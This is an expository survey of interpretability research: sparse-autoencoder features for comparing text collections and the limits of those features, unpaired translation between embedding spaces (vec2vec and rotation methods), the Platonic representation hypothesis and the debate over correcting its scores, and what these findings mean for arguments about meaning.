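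To compare two collections, the program calculates the share of documents in each collection in which a feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. In the chatbot example, the feature for offers of help would be active in 40 percent of the documents in one collection and 10 percent in the other. For real collections, a language model renames the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then judges whether each document has the property proposed in each hypothesis.

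Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 politely offered further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which came second. It also tended to point out ambiguities. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking how many had left "the basket", Grok-4 replied that the riddle mentioned no basket, then offered several interpretations.

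Another approach is to ask a language model for the differences directly. Jiang and colleagues tested both approaches on film descriptions sorted by genre and on chatbot answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 scored how well each result matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones, while direct questions to GPT-5 averaged 0.90 and 0.78. The scoring may have favored the features, because it covered the top five of them and GPT-5 was told to use the closest match in a list. Asking directly therefore worked at least as well on these known differences.

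In the harder comparison of one model with nine others, the judge confirmed more of the feature-based hypotheses than of those from a language model that listed differences prompt by prompt and then summarised or clustered them. The feature-based method also used 3.5 million tokens (words or word pieces), compared with 25 to 28 million for the language model. In comparisons of only two sets of answers, it used roughly half as many tokens as the language model, and the hypotheses were about equally reliable. These totals combine tokens from models of different sizes and prices, so they are only a rough guide to financial cost.

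The toolkit's second task is to find features that occur together unexpectedly, using a normalised version of PMI. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open language model, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for hope in the answers. Many of the mathematical answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu new prompts to test whether it had learned this pattern from the data. It had, and it also used the phrase for some programming questions that had several parts and mentioned a character. The related model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it.

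The other two tasks, clustering and retrieval, depend on choosing features by name. Ordinary embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by topic, such as money or time. When Jiang and colleagues kept only features related to step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how people wrote the solutions, for example with "First" and "Then". In retrieval, a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a text about loops when it used ordinary embeddings, and a text that kept repeating the same French words when it used the features.

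All four tasks are limited to properties for which the autoencoder has a feature. When Jiang and colleagues planted a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a larger collection, the main autoencoder detected the link between Croatian and emojis. A smaller one with about 16,000 features did not, probably because none of its feature names mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

### Full stops in human and AI text

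A feature can separate two collections for a reason unrelated to the question being studied. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 labelled text datasets, one of which mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The classifiers used only the vector at the end of each text, and the researchers found that AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

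The difference is real, but it probably reflects how somebody collected or cleaned the texts, like the traces of camera software in street photographs. A classifier that relied on it would fail if someone trimmed the spaces. Jiang and colleagues' toolkit would probably have missed it, because it keeps only the highest activation in each document, and almost every document contains a full stop.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found the problem without the autoencoder. They ran an ordinary classifier, trained on the original vectors, over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Across the 113 sets, classifiers built on features beat the best ordinary ones only 2.2 percent of the time. The practical advantage of features is that many already have names, so a researcher can see what a classifier relies on without further work.

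### Features from untrained networks

Features with accurate names can come from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting vectors. A language model named a sample of the autoencoders' features. It was then given passages with certain words marked and used a feature's name to predict whether the marked words activated that feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

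The second control suggests an explanation. Even a random network turns the same word into somewhat similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for *dog* and a language model can name it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. The naming score does not measure this difference, much as the scores in property inference hardly changed when the category labels were scrambled.

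The overlap does not occur everywhere. Heap and colleagues' smaller random models scored worse than the trained ones, as did a random one-layer model in earlier work. In another earlier study, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. A word such as *serendipitous* is rare, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is not necessarily rare.

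One reply is to require that features recur when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high naming scores on a random GPT-2, but the random network's features did not recur. Features from trained networks recur only in part. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of them. They regard the features as a useful way to divide up the space rather than a complete list of what the model uses. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) examined models' own dimensions instead of an autoencoder's features, and found no coherent features in random versions of three models.

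Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can still have 36 percent of its squared length in a newly learned direction. But interpretability scores also stayed high when the directions were fixed and the autoencoder learned only when to activate them.

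Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. The features the autoencoders recovered were mostly the common ones, so using them to compare two collections could easily miss a rare property.

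The results on random networks matter less for describing texts than for explaining a model. A feature that reliably marks the word *dog* is useful whatever network it comes from, though counting the word would take less computation.

Some researchers now doubt that networks need such a decomposition. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that in one language model about 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised a model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer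 of the cases they sampled. By contrast, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the workings of leading models is understood. If neurons turn out to be readable, they could serve as the features in a comparison of texts, but their names would need the same tests.

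### Whether a name holds on new text

A feature may fail to activate on passages similar to the ones used to name it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 passages that activated each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than poorly written passages.

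Most features passed, but Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the 10,000 they sampled. They left out features that were too rare or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened. Autoencoders with more features also did worse on average. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so that a feature for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because algebra has its own feature.

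Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Names can also be wrong. One feature was named "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concluded that two features respond to something broader than their published names, which refer to mathematical expressions and diabetes.

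Jiang and colleagues checked their features against a language model's judgements of whether each text fitted the feature's name. On chatbot answers, which resemble the autoencoder's training data, features from the 70-billion-parameter reader model agreed with those judgements better than features from an 8-billion-parameter one. On biology abstracts and general text, the larger reader model made little difference.

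These failures can make a feature show a difference between collections that does not exist. Suppose both chatbots offer further help in 40 percent of their answers, but the feature detects those offers only in English. If all the old chatbot's answers are in English and three quarters of the new one's are in French, the feature will be active in 40 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second, as in the earlier example. A judge that reads the answers, as in the toolkit's second step, should catch this mistake. But it will miss a real difference that no feature registers, because that difference never becomes a hypothesis for it to check.

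## Translating between embedding spaces without paired examples

A language model names the features of a sparse autoencoder by reading the texts that the vectors represent. Without those texts, an embedding is only a set of points and the distances between them. Those distances can still be enough to identify the points if there is a second set to compare them with.

Suppose two people each draw a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 and label the corners with their own symbols. Only one way of matching the corners preserves all the distances, because each corner lies between a different pair of sides. The corners of two identical squares can be matched in 24 ways, and 8 of them preserve the distances, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn or a flip. Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle would have 24 distance-preserving matchings, since January could correspond to any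 month and the order could run either way.

Distances therefore identify points only if the pattern of distances is irregular and nearly the same in both spaces. The pattern for a large collection of texts is probably irregular, because some topics crowd together and others lie far from everything else. We have to test whether two encoders produce nearly the same pattern.

### How vec2vec translates

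Different encoders usually give the same sentence unrelated vectors. To translate between two encoders' vectors, researchers normally embed the same texts with both and learn the conversion from the resulting pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that learns the conversion without pairs. It uses a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different passages, and has no access to the texts.

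For each encoder, vec2vec has an input network that converts the encoder's vectors into a shared latent space and an output network that converts them back. To translate a vector, vec2vec passes it through the first encoder's input network, then a network that all the encoders share, then the second encoder's output network.

Training combines several losses. The adversarial losses work as in a GAN, with the translator as the generator. They give the translated vectors the right overall distribution, but any single text could still end up in the wrong place. A reconstruction loss therefore penalizes changes to a vector after it is mapped into the latent space and back. A cycle loss does the same for translation into the other encoder's space and back. A translator could still satisfy both by swapping texts about tea with texts about coffee in one direction and reversing the swap in the other.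 A final loss makes this harder by keeping the dot products between translated vectors consistent with those in the target space. In one test, removing either the cycle loss or this final loss reduced the share of correct matches from 91 percent to zero.

Jha and colleagues scored each translation by finding the closest of 8,192 vectors from the target encoder and checking whether it belonged to the same text. They tested five text encoders in every combination. Three of the five are built on BERT, and their vectors are so similar that the closest one was right at least 99 percent of the time without translation. Combinations of these three are therefore a weak test of the method. In the other 14 combinations, the closest vector was right 82 to 100 percent of the time, and the correct vector's average rank was between 1.02 and 2.88, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing.

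The cosine between a translated vector and the correct one is less informative than the share of correct matches. For one pair of encoders, the cosine was 0.87 and 95 percent of the matches were correct. A baseline method reached 0.85 for the same pair with no correct matches, presumably because the target encoder gives even unrelated texts similar vectors.

Jha and colleagues trained the translators on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, and the translators were less reliable on other kinds of text. In the same 14 combinations, they correctly matched 53 to 100 percent of 800 tweets, but only 1 to 60 percent of medical records. Translation to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, was correct 0 to 72 percent of the time. Training was also unstable, so the researchers repeated it several times and kept the best run.

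Translated vectors still carried information about the documents. For tweets, the closest of 19 topic labels was right 24 to 38 percent of the time, about as often as with an encoder's own vectors. For medical records, the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one for 9 to 36 percent of patients in the 14 harder combinations. The range was 3 to 20 percent without translation and 76 to 100 percent with an encoder's own vectors. Jha and colleagues also reconstructed rough texts from the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For the best pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information, including names and dates, about up to 80 percent of the emails.

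The words in these results came from the second encoder, which can turn the name of a disease into a vector. The pattern of distances showed which vectors correspond, but connecting those vectors to diseases required information from outside the pattern.

### Rotations between encoders and between brains

A simpler method uses the idea of the triangles more directly. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, first groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, on the assumption that both collections cover the same recurring themes. The program computes the cosine between every two cluster centres within each space. It then looks for the matching π of centres that maximises

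Σ S_A(i, j) × S_B(π(i), π(j))

where S_A(i, j) is the cosine between centres i and j in the first space, and S_B is the same for the second. Suppose three centres have cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with one another in both spaces. Counting each pair once, the correct matching gives 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A matching that confuses the first two cosines gives 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.37.

The program then describes every text by its cosine similarities to the matched centres. It pairs each vector in the first space with the average of the vectors in the second that have the most similar descriptions. It fits a rotation to these rough pairs, uses the rotation to find better pairs, and repeats. The clusters vary from run to run, so the program combines several runs before fitting the rotation.

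Dar reports that this rotation method matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 vectors instead of two million, on an ordinary processor. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, although Dar's final conversion can distort them slightly because it is a running average of rotations. A neural network could bend one space until it fits the other, so the rotation method's success is better evidence that the encoders' spaces already have nearly the same shape.

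In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) applied Dar's method to brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs, most of them up to three times. They trained a separate encoder for each person to give similar vectors to repeated viewings of the same photograph. To find the rotation between two people, they used only photographs that just one of them had seen. They computed ten candidate rotations for each pair and chose the ones that were most consistent with one another, so that rotating from the first person to the second and then to a third gave nearly the same result as rotating directly from the first to the third.

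The test used 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. After the rotation, the correct photograph ranked 2.70 on average, compared with 258 for guessing, and it came first 78 percent of the time. A rotation fitted to paired photographs achieved an average rank of 1.68 and came first 88 percent of the time, so matching without pairs was only somewhat less accurate. The correlation between two people's tables of dissimilarities was only 0.63, so finding the right match evidently does not require the distances to agree perfectly.

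### The hypothesis of one shared representation

Jha and colleagues interpret their results as support for a strong version of the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The hypothesis is that neural networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should come to represent it in the same way.

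Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect different models to learn similar representations. The more tasks a model is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, which leaves models less room to differ. Larger models can also represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to both reach the best solution, if there is one.

Their main evidence comes from comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption according to the language model. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. If three did, the image scored 0.3. Better language models had higher average scores. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

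Agreement between two text encoders is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because both learn from similar text and so from similar co-occurrences. Agreement between images and text is harder to explain this way. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis is limited because different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Correcting the scores for chance and size

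Large models can appear more similar merely because they are large. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes, width and depth. Width affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all the pairwise similarities in one space with those in the other. For unrelated vectors, CKA grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples, a ratio that reached 8 in this comparison. Width barely affects the overlap of nearest neighbours, which is about 10/1,023, or 0.01, by chance at any width. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers, for example, have 768 pairs.

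To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and took as a threshold t the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the score is below t. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2.

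Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall shape of the space.

An item's nearest neighbours depend on how many items there are to choose from. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest one percent, and many resemble the original only loosely. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between the neighbours from one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's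 may be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of a million or more, so the larger collection alone cannot explain the drop.

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would give with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale. When they counted the nearest one percent of items instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew, which suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so sparse captions explain only part of the disagreement. The upward trend also did not continue in recent language models when the researchers ranked them by tests of knowledge and reasoning, though it partly continued when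 they used the older language tests.

Two further papers disagree about whether the overall shape also converges. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that convergence extends to the global structure. They compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items by links of the smallest possible total length, and found that the trees overlapped more for more capable models, even after the correction for chance. Distances agreed much less. When a shared link counted for only 0.39 if its lengths in the two models differed by 10 percent, the scores fell to 35 percent of their original value for the trees and 39 percent for nearest neighbours. Stricter versions of the score also flattened the increase with capability.

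Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 percent of the links that the trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the trend in CKA. It uses the highest score among shuffled captions, which depends on how many dimensions a model's vectors effectively use and may come from a different layer than the real score. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into −0.85, a drop they could predict from each model's vectors alone. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, similarity still increased with language model size. They consider global convergence an open question.

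Some similarity between language models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. This explanation works less well for images and captions, because the two networks receive entirely different inputs.

There is good evidence that image and text models represent broad categories similarly, and that among 2024 models this similarity increased with ability. There is much weaker evidence that they share a single representation, which would also require their fine distinctions and distances to match.

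### Similar arrangements in distant domains

In 1970, long before language models, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that a mental representation need not resemble its object. The representation of a square does not have to be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash. They used the term "second-order isomorphism" for this match between two sets of relations rather than between the things themselves. Neuroscientists later developed the idea into representational similarity analysis, which builds a table of dissimilarities for each system and correlates the two tables. The figure of 0.63 for the brain scans is such a correlation.

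Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used the method to compare two domains within one language model, Gemma 2 2B. The first domain was 18 words and phrases for states of water, from *ice* to *boiling water*, and the second was temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each concept, they averaged the model's internal vectors over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not. The texts about water contained no temperatures written in digits, and the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words.

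Cowley and colleagues then computed "moves", the differences between two vectors in the same domain. The move from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponds to the move from 1 to 100 °C. If this water move is more similar to *cold water* to *hot water* than to *cool water* to *warm water*, then the move from 1 to 100 °C should be more similar to 8 to 55 °C than to 15 to 35 °C. They tested this over all pairs of 49 moves and found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two domains.

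Shuffling the labels still gave an average correlation of 0.31, because two moves that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels are. The real correlation should be compared with 0.31, not zero. The reported p-value is at most 0.0002, so probably none of the 5,000 shuffles reached the real correlation.

Corresponding moves nevertheless pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, so a search for one "warmer" direction that serves both water and temperatures would find almost nothing. A small example shows how the arrangements within the two domains can still be identical. Let two moves in one domain be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and the corresponding moves in the other be (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The cosine within each domain is 0.71, but every cosine between the domains is zero.

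Metaphors gave similar results. The arrangement of words about war, such as *attack* and *defend*, resembled that of words about argument, such as *criticise* and *justify*, although the texts used *attack* only in its literal sense. The arrangements for size and importance also matched, as did those for food and ideas. The last match was fragile, since at one layer it lost significance when the researchers removed a single pair with a poor vector. Among five professions with parallel roles, such as doctor and patient or lawyer and client, only 2 of 10 comparisons passed the test. The clear results for temperature and the metaphors recurred in two larger models.

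The shuffles show that the expected pairing is better than a random one, but they do not show that temperature is the reason. Water words and degrees each form an ordered scale. In the theory that Karkada and colleagues applied to months and years, any quantity whose values co-occur less often the farther apart they are produces the same family of curves, so two unrelated scales might also match. Comparing the water words with prices or page numbers would test this. The objection applies less to the match between war and argument, because those words do not form a scale.

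### Whether relations amount to meaning

These experiments are relevant to a dispute about whether a system trained only on text can learn what words mean. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that it cannot. They define meaning as the relation between the form of language and something outside it, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. In their best-known example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. A bear then attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never connected *bear* or *stick* with anything in the world.

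Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts (its role). Meaning cannot consist only of reference to objects, since people understand words like *justice* without an object to point to. On this view, finding out what a model's internal states mean requires examining how they relate to one another. This resembles the strong reading of the distributional hypothesis, except that it concerns relations inside the model rather than patterns of use in a text.

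Translation without pairs weakens one argument for Bender and Koller's side, that relations among symbols can never determine what the symbols stand for. They can if a second structure has nearly the same irregular pattern and known links to the world. An octopus with its own visual memories of islands, sticks and bears could in principle match them to the words on the cable. Researchers have matched images to text in this way, but according to Koepke and colleagues only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories. In large collections, images and text agree only coarsely, so the same approach probably would not identify individual photographs.

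Bender and Koller could accept all of this, because the second structure supplies the link to the world that they say text lacks. Piantadosi and Hill could accept it too, because they count the relations as part of the meaning even before any matching. The two sides disagree about what to call meaning, and measuring similarity cannot settle that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that the convergence hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes the content of a representation, and suggests looking at the tasks for which a system uses its representations.

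Use also matters on Piantadosi and Hill's view, because a concept's role includes what a system does with it. Cowley and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation between arrangements, not that the model relies on it. One could test whether it does by moving the vector for *boiling water* to the position of *cool water* within its own domain and checking whether the model's answers about temperature change to match.
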